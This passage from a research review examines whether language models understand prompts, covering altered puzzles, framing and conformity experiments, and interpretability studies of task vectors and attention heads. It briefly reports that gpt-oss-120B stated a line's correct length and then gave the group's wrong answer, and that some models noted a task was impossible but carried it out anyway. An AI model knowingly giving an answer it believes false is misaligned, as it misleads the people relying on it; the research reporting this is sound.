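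B's share rose much less with reasoning switched on (from 0.3 to 25.4 percent) than with it off (from 5.4 to 81.1 percent). This may be because working through the cases shows that A is safe under both prompts. Wang and Zhang treat this comparison as exploratory, and the two groups contained different numbers of responses, so other differences between the models could explain the result.

### What stability would show

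Stable answers under rewording are evidence that a model understands an instruction only if its answers also change when the task changes. A model that ignored the instruction, or had memorised the test answers, would also give the same answers however the instruction was worded. Webson and Pavlick made a similar complaint about T0, which they found "too robust" because it often scored similarly with proper and absurd instructions.

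Instability doesn't rule out understanding either. Psychologists have known for decades that people make different choices when the same outcomes are worded differently, and we don't usually conclude that they failed to understand the options. Some wordings are also clearer than others. Wahle reports that rewording instructions improved models' results by about 6 percent on tasks such as summarisation, and a clearer instruction would often help a person too. It is harder to argue that a model understands an instruction when a hash sign changes its answer.

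A better test would combine both predictions by asking a model in five different ways whether the sentence follows from the passage about rabbits, then in five other ways whether the two share many words. A model that responds to the instruction's meaning should answer "no" to the first five and "yes" to the rest. A model that ignores the instruction would give the same answer all ten times, and one that reacts to superficial features of the wording would give a mixture within each group. Passing would be good evidence that the model uses the instruction's meaning to choose between tasks. But both tasks are familiar, so it would not show that the model could learn a new one from an instruction.

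## When a familiar frame does not fit the problem

Familiar formats normally help a model because they trigger a task it has learned, but an edited version of a famous puzzle can trigger the wrong task. If somebody changes the question but keeps the puzzle looking the same, a reader who understands the question should notice and give a new answer. A system that only recognises the type of puzzle should give the well-known answer to the original.

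### Three ants and some hungry lions

In a well-known puzzle, three ants stand on the corners of a triangle. Each picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. How likely is it that two of them collide? The ants can choose their directions in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and they avoid each other only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, so

P(collision) = 1 − 2/8 = 3/4

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) changed a few words of the ant puzzle so that all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". Ants that all walk clockwise never meet head-on, so the answer is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, after counting eight combinations of directions when the new wording allows only one.

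In one model's explanation, the phrase meant "randomly pick a direction". That reading is plausible, since nobody can choose at random from a single option, and a person who knew the original might also assume a typo.

The answers to another riddle, in which a condemned man must choose between three rooms, are harder to excuse. In the usual version, the lions in one room haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead and the room is safe. The researchers changed this to three days. All three models still chose the lions, saying they would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone. The official answer is the room full of raging fires, because the fires are in a fireplace, but that is debatable too.

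The full set contains 25 puzzles and 149 variants with changed answers. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 11 models, getting 59.7 percent of the variants right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.4 and GPT-4o scored 29.5, while five small open models scored between 22.1 and 49.7. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect but give no figures, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They also write that the models do much worse than humans, but they report no scores for people solving the puzzles. Their "human" accuracies are people's grades of the models' answers. People might not do very well either on riddles like the one about the lions.

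Reasoning models did better. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 got wrong. The researchers also wrote a prompt that told models to read the problem twice, not to use memorised solutions or assume standard interpretations, and to check the answer against the question. It raised the scores of the five open models by 4.7 to 10.1 points, a small gain given that the prompt nearly told them the familiar solution was wrong.

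### Puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious and called the results "unpuzzles". In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour?

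No single colour can take over. At each meeting, two colours each lose one member and the third gains two, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For one colour to take over, the other two must both reach zero, which is possible only if they started with a difference that is a multiple of three. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three.

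The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15, so each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but it adapted the long argument from the original to show that the old obstacle no longer applied, and never pointed out the simple pairing.

Across all 97 puzzles, GPT-4o scored 75.3 percent on the originals and 19.6 percent on the trivial versions. o1 fell from 86.7 to 59.8 percent, and o3 from 87.6 to 74.2 percent. Annotators found material carried over from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. Of these, 22 were wrong and almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

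These failures could still mean that the models find the simple problems hard. To check this, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a rival. These are the percentages of correct answers on the 64 problems:

| Model | Original | Trivial version | Trivial version, new setting |
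|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model tested did better in the new setting, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle was part of the problem. How much of the loss it explains varies by model. GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost, but o1 regained only 9 of 27. On these 64 problems, o3 did not do worse on the trivial versions.

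### Walking to the car wash

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. In February 2026, a new trick question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. It looks like an ordinary question about a short trip, for which walking is good advice, but the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking, and that only five of the 53 models in a later test were right every time.

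Li and colleagues compared trips to the car wash with trips to a coffee shop at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For seven models with published weights, they calculated

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

which is positive when the model favours walking. If the need for the car settled the matter, the score for the car wash would be negative at every distance and wouldn't depend on it. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the score for coffee, only lower by a roughly constant amount. Six models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although the reason for taking the car is the same at any distance.

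The seventh model, gpt-oss-120B, correctly favoured driving to the car wash throughout, but its preference for walking was already weak when the errand was coffee. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only 0.9, and changing the errand to a car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5. Its score still depended on distance much as the other models' did.

A model can therefore recommend driving without taking the hidden requirement properly into account. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the requirement. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. They define

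selectivity = P(C | requirement applies) − P(C | requirement removed)

where C is the option that the requirement calls for. A model that always chooses C scores zero, even though it gets every question of the usual kind right.

| | C chosen when the requirement applies | C chosen when it is removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
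| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18 percent of trials it acted on one that no longer existed. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real requirement. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select the questions. The models still had trouble when an object had to be at the destination. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46 percent of the time on average.

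Changing the prompt can greatly improve performance on the original question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered it wrong in all 20 trials with a bare prompt, and again when the prompt only added a role. A prompt that made the model set out the situation, task, action and result raised the score to 85 percent. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), this kind of prompt worked in 100 of 100 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Inside two longer prompts like those developers use in products, it worked in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

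Neither experiment included a version in which walking was right, so the prompt may just have favoured driving. All 100 successful answers in the follow-up also mentioned that the car has to be there, which counts against this explanation. But when Li and colleagues tried three general prompts on four models, only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity significantly, and by just 0.04. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it no better at spotting real requirements, and it acted on absent requirements about 5 points more often.

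### Noticing a problem and acting on it

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that fall for such traps lack the relevant knowledge. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and added numbers that could prompt calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5 percent, while eight of the 12 models did so in less than 30 percent. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers kept items that had already made a model fail.

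Sometimes a model pointed out the problem and then carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. Each model answered correctly in over 90 percent of these cases. The researchers concluded that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it.

That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence, because the models had already mentioned the problem in the retested cases. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the problem and then complied on 13.2 percent of the items. The retest left out another 41.1 percent, where it complied with no sign of having noticed the problem.

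Wu and colleagues also reported that models avoided many more traps when told to first check whether a task was feasible. But none of the requests was feasible, so a prompt that made a model reject everything would have scored just as well.

### Naming the experiment

Researchers can also leave a problem unchanged and tell the model what type of problem it is. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, did this with classic psychology experiments. In the best known of these, which is about framing, a disease threatens 600 people. Some participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Others choose between 400 dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. The outcomes are the same, but people tend to choose the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

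Bose measured this tendency in gpt-oss-120B as

effect = P(certain option | gains) − P(certain option | losses)

An effect of zero means the wording makes no difference. The effect in people is about 0.50. Bose used the disease problem and an invented story with the same structure. In the prompt, Bose either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task.

| | Not named | Named |
|---|---|---|
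| Standard scenario | 0.020 | 0.619 |
| Invented scenario | 0.019 | 0.787 |

When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model nearly always chose the certain option, however the outcomes were worded. When the prompt named it, the model chose the certain option in 99.4 percent of trials with the standard gains version and 37.5 percent with the losses version, which gives the effect of 0.619.

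If the model were repeating the textbook result from memory, the effect should have been larger on the textbook scenario than on the invented one. Bose suggests that the model may have learned more generally that framing experiments are supposed to show a difference between gains and losses, and that it produces one to match. He says he cannot distinguish this from the model behaving differently because the prompt reveals a test. The larger effect on invented material is also weak evidence because it comes from comparing only two stories.

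An experiment on conformity fits the idea of a script even better. Several scripted participants give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and then the model answers. gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3 percent of trials when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't. In some answers it gave the correct length and then said it was going along with the group. However, two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. Naming a study of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, had no effect on gpt-oss-120B either. So naming a famous experiment in the prompt doesn't always make a model reproduce its result.

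These results are poor evidence that the model fails to understand. A prompt presented as a replication of a famous conformity experiment could reasonably be read as a request to behave like one of its participants, and an actor who did so would have understood the request. The results are a better argument against naming the experiment when researchers want to find out how a model normally chooses.

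### Questions that suggest an answer

A question can mislead without resembling any famous problem. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on cases from law, medicine and finance that experts had labelled. In one case, someone asks whom to name in a small claim against a national chain whose local store has closed. The experts classed this as a question about courts. The researchers then asked the models "Is this a consumer question?", sometimes adding that the person was dissatisfied with the store. They also tried many similar versions, without changing the facts of the case.

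In the multiple-choice tests, models scored 55 to 62 percent on neutral questions, 70 to 90 percent when the question favoured the right option, and 48 to 62 percent when it favoured a wrong one. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the question itself. Mistral 7B scored 27.5 percent when the question named a wrong option, but 85.2 percent when the question was neutral and only an added premise pointed to a wrong option.

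Larger models were less swayed in either direction. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered every version of a question correctly in 73.2 percent of cases when the versions favoured the right option, but in only 23.1 percent when they favoured a particular wrong one. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 and 51.5 percent. The smaller model's higher score when the versions favoured the right option was therefore probably due in part to a tendency to agree.

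In the yes-or-no tests, no model answered all versions of any case correctly. But each case had at least 54 versions, and when every answer must be right, as on CL-bench, a model with a small error rate will still fail often. A model that was right 95 percent of the time, with its errors spread at random, would pass only about 6 percent of cases.

The average accuracy of 52 to 61 percent is more worrying, since guessing would give 50. But some labels are debatable, because a complaint against a store is arguably also a consumer question. The models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and none had more than 70 billion parameters.

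### How familiar content affects people

People's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about. The standard demonstration is a puzzle by psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone, and only about one in ten gets it right.

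The cards can also stand for customers in a bar. They show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. Most people now correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the two versions have the same logical form.

In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave people and language models Wason's task and two other kinds of logic problem. Both people and models were more accurate when the content supported the logic. But on Wason's task, the large models did much better than the people and made different mistakes.

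Most people fail the card task but use the word "if" correctly when the problem is set in a bar, so their failure doesn't show that they don't understand the word. Similarly, a model that gives the stock answer to an altered puzzle has failed to apply the reasoning it needed in that case, but it may still be able to apply it elsewhere. The improvement on the rewritten unpuzzles shows that models sometimes can.

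The comparison is limited because familiar content makes Wason's hard card problem easier, whereas it makes the easy unpuzzles harder. A closer human parallel is asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. Many answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. They understand the question well enough to be embarrassed when someone points out the mistake, but they don't notice the changed name when they answer.

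If understanding a task includes detecting when it changes, a model that answers that lions are dead after three days without food has not understood the riddle as written. To show that the model cannot solve the simple problem at all, a researcher would have to remove the resemblance to the famous riddle and see the model fail again. On the unpuzzles with a new setting, o1 still got 41 percent wrong.

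## How tasks are represented inside the model

Almost all the evidence so far comes from what models write. A model that has identified the task and one that only matches surface patterns may write the same answer, so researchers have also looked inside the model. They look for a task representation, a pattern of activity that encodes which task the model is doing and affects its answer. If an instruction to give the opposite of "push" and a list of solved examples produce the same pattern, the model is responding to something other than wording that the two prompts have in common.

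### Three tools

A language model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer it has a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token, and the layer updates it:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of a further network

An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, a head can carry information about "Japan" to the last token of "The capital city of Japan is", where the model predicts the next word. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in much of this work, has 1,024 heads.

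After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same conversion earlier, to the output of a single head, to see which words that output makes most likely. For one head, on the prompt about Japan, those words are "cities" and "towns".

Activation patching tests whether particular activity inside the model affects its answer. Researchers record activity in one run, copy it into another and check whether the answer changes. If activity recorded from questions about capitals makes the model answer "Tokyo" after the bare prompt "Japan:", that activity must have carried information about the task.

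### Task vectors and function vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) tests whether a model first condenses the examples in a prompt into a rule and then applies it. The prompts looked like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". An ordinary run can't show whether this happens, because the model has access to the examples at every layer. So the researchers ran the examples with a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. The second run contained no examples, so any information about the task had to come from that vector.

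Across 18 simple tasks and models with up to 30 billion parameters, the patched runs kept about 80 to 90 percent of the models' accuracy with examples. Without the examples or the vector, the models reached only 10 to 20 percent. Hendel and colleagues called the saved vector a task vector. They also left the examples for one task in the prompt and patched in the vector for another. When the examples put verbs in the past tense and the vector came from a task that added "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95 percent of the time. In two other pairings, the model followed the patched-in task 77 and 78 percent of the time.

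Reading these vectors as words gave mixed results. For translation from French to English, the ten most probable words included "English" and "equivalent", but also "Mason" and "Santi".

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, independently found much the same thing and traced it to particular heads. They shuffled the labels in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed a rule. Then they replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on intact prompts, and measured

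effect = P(right answer | shuffled examples, head patched) − P(right answer | shuffled examples)

The function vector for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was the sum of the outputs of the ten attention heads with the largest average effects. Adding this vector to a query without examples raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a vector from a larger set of heads raised it from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. The tests included only queries that the model got right when it had ten examples, so these figures show how much of an existing ability the vector could bring out.

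The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but when given the vector for capitals, it wrote "you think of Amsterdam".

According to Todd and colleagues, a function vector triggers a task but doesn't perform it. Its effect dropped sharply when they added it in the late layers, which suggests that the layers after it have to perform the task. This is close to what Reynolds and McDonell meant by task location, in that the vector points to a procedure already in the weights.

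A supporter of the constrained-generation view could reply that the vector for capitals just makes city names more likely. To test this kind of explanation, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 top words as the originals. The substitute for capitals reached 58.1 percent accuracy, against 83.2 percent for the original, while the substitute for antonyms reached 4.8 percent, against 48.2 percent. Favouring the right kind of word may therefore explain much of the effect for capitals, but it explains hardly any of it for antonyms.

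Some function vectors can even be combined into a new one. To make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues calculated

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

where each term on the right is the vector for a simpler task. The result was right 60 percent of the time, while ten ordinary examples achieved only 32 percent. But the same method failed for translating the last word into French, where it scored 6 percent and ordinary examples scored 45. GPT-J can therefore build some tasks out of parts, as Tong and colleagues' account of new tasks would suggest, but not reliably.

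How these vectors form is still unclear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, the vector may be more like a blend of examples than a rule.

### Instructions and examples

These experiments took their vectors from examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". For comparison, it used text unrelated to the task, including instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the instruction vectors also raised accuracy on queries given without instructions or examples, from below 20 percent to above 50 percent.

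However, the vectors came from mostly different heads. Of the 20 heads with the largest effects, instructions and examples shared four in Llama-3.1-8B and seven in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. If someone picked two sets of 20 at random from 1,024 heads, they would on average share

20 × 20 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.4

heads. Four is well above chance, but it leaves 16 of the 20 different. Davidson and colleagues concluded that instructions and examples engage partly overlapping mechanisms and don't produce a common representation, at least not one that function vectors can reveal. They acknowledge that they can't prove that no common representation exists.

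Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which could explain why prompts with both instructions and examples often do well. But for some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit probably came from the size of the combined vector.

They also found that vectors from examples worked well both before and after instruction tuning, while vectors from instructions generally worked better after it. In three of the untuned models, adding an instruction vector from the tuned version brought accuracy close to the tuned model's level. So the untuned models could already do these tasks, and tuning seems to have improved the connection from an instruction to the task.

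### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a common representation in a different way. They studied 13 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, and 17 simple tasks such as naming antonyms, plurals, capitals and the makers of products. Changing the prompt could change accuracy on the same antonym questions by a factor of four. Their main results come from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B.

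They first listed words that describe each task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. Then they read the output of every head as words. They counted a head as a lexical task head if at least one of its top ten words was on the list in at least 10 percent of prompts of a given style. These are some of the readings for two heads:

| Head | Prompt | Top words include |
|---|---|---|
| First | The capital city of Japan is | cities, towns |
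| First | England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | cities, towns |
| First | The company that produces Mini E is | companies, firms |
| Second | The antonym of push is | opposite, reverse |
| Second | narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push: | reverse, opposite |

The prompt "The capital city of Japan is" contains the word "city", so a head could produce "cities" by copying part of the prompt. In the rows with examples, the list of countries and capitals contains no such word, so the model must have derived "cities" from the examples.

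Next, Yang and colleagues identified the lexical task heads separately for instructions and for examples, using prompts that led to correct answers. On average, the two prompt styles shared 73 percent of these heads in the main model. Unrelated tasks often used different heads, while related tasks had many in common. A shared head could still produce different outputs for different tasks, as the first head in the table shows.

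The researchers then patched the heads' average activity into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the activity came from examples or from one of several differently worded instructions. Patching activity from questions about currencies into the same heads didn't have this effect on questions about capitals. The heads therefore carried a task-specific signal that was similar however the prompt presented the task. Patching recovered between 10 and 90 percent of performance, depending on the task.

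This is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' results, because the lexical task heads are mostly different from the heads that produce function vectors. A model seems to have some heads whose role depends on how the prompt presents the task, and others whose role largely doesn't.

The criterion for a lexical task head is loose, and the word lists often describe the kind of answer more than the task. The word "cities" fits both a question about Japan's capital and one about its second-largest city. Locating a park and locating a landmark have nearly the same list, with words like "country" and "nation". Yang and colleagues found comparable heads when three newer language models wrote their own lists. The results are therefore less likely to depend on the researchers' choice of words, but this doesn't show that the heads encode more than the type of answer.

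### Why some prompts fail

Yang and colleagues use these heads to explain prompt sensitivity. They also found what they call retrieval heads, whose outputs correspond to the answer, such as "Tokyo". On their account, retrieval heads produce various associations with Japan, including its capital, its language and kimonos, and the signal from the lexical task heads leads the model to output the relevant one.

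This can go wrong in two ways. If the signal is weak, the model may answer with a free association. When asked who makes the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gives the film's title instead of "Dodge". A prompt can also activate a competing task. After the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model answered "America", apparently because the second example made the task look like naming a product's country.

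Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that failed. Adding examples also strengthened the signal. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be how a model accumulates evidence about the task, as in the Bayesian account of prompts by Bigelow and colleagues.

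To test for a causal effect, researchers took prompts that had failed and replaced the output of the lexical task heads with a scaled-up average of their output on successful prompts. This corrected some of the failures. More retrieval heads also produced the right answer when the signal was stronger.

Strengthening the signal fixed some failed prompts, but this doesn't show that a weak signal caused each failure, since a stronger signal might also overcome some other problem. Too large a boost also damages the output. When Yang and colleagues boosted the heads for "Python" while the model was completing JavaScript programs, a moderate boost made it switch to Python 90 percent of the time. In one published example, it wrote the Python inside JavaScript comments. With a larger boost, it only repeated the word "Python".

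The evidence on rival tasks is more limited. In one test, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, which fit both "choose the even number" and "choose the first number". The researchers counted only the even number as correct, and the model scored 0 percent. With examples that ruled out the first number, it scored 94 percent. But choosing the first number was a valid reading of the ambiguous examples, so the 0 percent doesn't show that the model misunderstood them. The missile example is similarly ambiguous, since North Korea is both the missile's country and its maker. The number test does show that the model's internal signals changed along with its interpretation. The ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for choosing the even number and more for choosing the first.

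Models might also give stock answers to altered puzzles because the famous version acts as a rival task. That would fit the finding that a new setting improved results, but Yang and colleagues studied much simpler tasks than these puzzles.

### Separate heads for recognition and learning

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked inside six models for the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had separated by changing labels. The models had 3 to 34 billion parameters, and the tasks were mostly classification, such as judging whether a review is positive. Yang and colleagues call a head a recognition head if it favours the possible labels over other words, and a learning head if it favours the right label over the wrong ones.

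They measure this by using the fact that every label corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors. The recognition score r is the length of the part of a head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label directions. With two labels, the learning score is

(push towards the right label − push towards the wrong label) ÷ r

This example uses invented numbers and assumes the two label directions are at right angles. One head pushes towards "positive" and "negative" by 3 each. Its recognition score is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, and its learning score is 0 because it pushes equally towards both labels. Another head pushes towards "positive" by 2 and away from "negative" by 1. Its recognition score is lower, at √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2, but if the review is positive, its learning score is higher, at (2 + 1) ÷ 2.2 ≈ 1.3.

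In the real models, few of the heads that scored highest for recognition also scored highest for learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue also report that disabling each type of head affected the two abilities separately. So the two abilities that Pan and colleagues inferred from accuracy scores seem to depend on largely different heads.

The recognition heads overlapped strongly with induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what came after them. After a series of reviews that each end with "Sentiment:" and a label, an induction head can promote "positive" and "negative" because those words followed the earlier colons. On average, the top 10 percent of induction heads ranked around the top 20 percent for recognition but around the middle for learning, roughly as random heads would. The learning heads attended more to the new review, which is necessary for choosing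 between the labels.

This finding gives some support to the constrained-generation view. If recognition in this sense is largely copying labels that appeared earlier, a model can do it without identifying the task. But Reynolds and McDonell meant much more than copying labels when they wrote about recognising a task, and copying can't explain how a head comes to signal "opposite" when that word isn't in the prompt.

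### When the signal appears

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, using prompts in which each example had the same question-and-answer format. They found that the models do not simply work out the task gradually as they read the examples and then retain it.

Researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the task from the model's activity at various points in the prompt. After the first full example, the classifiers were almost always right, even at formatting tokens that were the same for every task. Different tasks use different words, which makes them easier to tell apart, but accuracy remained high for a group of tasks that shared a vocabulary. The researchers also patched activity from each of these points into a prompt without examples. For most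 tasks, this led the model to perform the task only when the activity came from the colon just before an answer. Activity from other points had almost no effect, although the classifiers could identify the task there.

Information about the task was therefore present nearly everywhere, but the form that could make the model perform the task appeared mainly just before it answered. This is a good reason to be careful about claiming that a model "represents" something because a classifier can detect it, since the model may not be using that information, or not yet.

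More examples made the patched vectors more effective on 12 of 14 simple tasks. The exceptions were two counting tasks, one about colours and one about fruits. After 32 examples, the models were much better at counting, but a patched vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and that a single vector may not be able to encode or start that process.

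The representation of a task with several parts can also be spread across tokens. When a prompt required a different operation on each of several words, the vector before the answer mostly supported only the first operation. Signals for the later operations formed at the commas between the answers, shortly before the model used them. But a single vector could sometimes support a longer answer when the task was to repeat one operation or rearrange a whole list. Li and colleagues patched only one token at one layer at a time, so they could easily have missed representations spread more widely.

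### From a signal to a grasp of the task

These results count against the idea that a model only matches the surface of its prompt. A question about a capital and a list of countries with their capitals share few words, yet they activate many of the same heads, and copying that activity into a bare prompt makes the model name capitals. But the results don't refute every version of the constrained-generation view. Yang and colleagues describe the task signal as a filter that narrows the many facts about Japan to the one requested in the prompt. Prompts do narrow what a model is likely to write, but in these cases they do so partly through a signal for the task.

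The results support the task-recognition view most strongly. All 17 tasks are familiar, and models already contained many of the same lexical task heads, with similar effects, before instruction tuning. The results provide much less evidence about whether a model can learn a new rule. Yang, Cho and Inoue found heads that connect texts with labels, but judging the sentiment of a review is a familiar task.

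How far the findings extend is also uncertain. Most of the tasks have one-word answers and short names, but no single token could summarise "check this contract for inconsistencies". On the tasks where patching recovered only about 10 percent of performance, most of the computation must happen elsewhere. On three two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located, patching recovered 12 to 50 percent. Outside researchers can generally do these experiments only on models with published weights, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

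A shared signal with a clear effect may still be only a switch, which would favour the earlier comparison with a vending machine over the one with a translator. A vending machine can enter the same internal state whether a customer presses a picture of a cola or types its number. An engineer could copy that state into another machine and get a cola, and a weak contact would explain why the button sometimes fails. The signals in language models are more flexible, since some combine and they work in sentences unlike the original prompts.

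Yang and colleagues compared tasks that are easy to tell apart, such as naming a country's capital and naming its currency. A more demanding test would use pairs of prompts that look almost the same but pose different problems, such as the riddle about lions that haven't eaten for three years and its version with three days. If the internal signal changed with the problem, the model would at least have detected the difference, even if it still gave the answer to the original riddle.

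## Whose understanding prompt refinement shows

People rarely write a good prompt at the first attempt. They read the model's answers, change the prompt and try again. They usually know which answers are right, so better answers may reflect their understanding of the task as much as the model's.

### Sabeti's repair

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes how Sabeti found and fixed a fault in his prompt. GPT-3 had classified "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, with "yo" twice as probable as the next candidate for the first token. Sabeti reread the prompt and noticed that both of its "How" questions were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones, about changing a tyre and how a radio works. GPT-3 then answered that a hard drive stores data on a spinning disk, and "yo" was no longer among the ten most probable first tokens.

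Sabeti compared the error with his examples, guessed the cause and wrote the remedy on his own. But GPT-3 already had the information about hard drives, and it made good use of the two new examples. It then answered "How is paper made?" and still dismissed five of the six nonsense questions in the test that began with "How", such as "How much does red weigh?" So GPT-3 must have been using the rest of the question too, rather than just treating "How" as a sign of a sensible question.

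The reason the repair worked is less clear. Tyres, radios and hard drives are all technology, so the new examples may have helped because of their subject rather than their first word.

Sabeti then rewrote four of his nonsense examples as sensible questions, and GPT-3 dismissed the first rewrite of three of them. It answered "What is the square root of 16?" but narrowly failed to answer "How do you spackle a wall?" It dismissed three different questions about rainbows in Hawaii. It also dismissed "Where do people learn to play piano?" and "Where do I learn to play piano?", but answered "How do I learn to play piano?" with "Practice."

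Sabeti chose that last wording because it was probably more common. But both "Where" questions in his prompt were nonsense, the same flaw he had just repaired for "How", which suggests another explanation for why the piano questions failed. If that is the reason, his repair worked only for "How", and GPT-3 had not picked up that the first word of a question doesn't matter.

His headline score leaves out these rewrites and five sensible questions that closely resembled nonsense questions from the test. GPT-3 answered all five. For example, it dismissed "How many eyes does a foot have?" but said that a chicken has two. The questions it failed resembled examples in the prompt, while these five resembled questions outside it. All five also began with "How", so the repair may have helped GPT-3 answer them.

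### What a revision can do

The simplest kind of revision adds missing information. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks when to visit Paris. The question alone may get a hasty, general answer, but the answer is likely to be more useful if the user adds that they love the off-season. A human travel agent couldn't have guessed that preference either, so the first answer doesn't show a misunderstanding.

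A revision can also remove an ambiguity. Sabeti's original examples fitted two rules, "dismiss nonsense" and "dismiss nonsense and anything that begins with 'How'", and the new examples ruled out the second. The prompt stated the first rule in words, so a person would hardly have considered the second. An ambiguity that exists only for the model is evidence of how the model reads.

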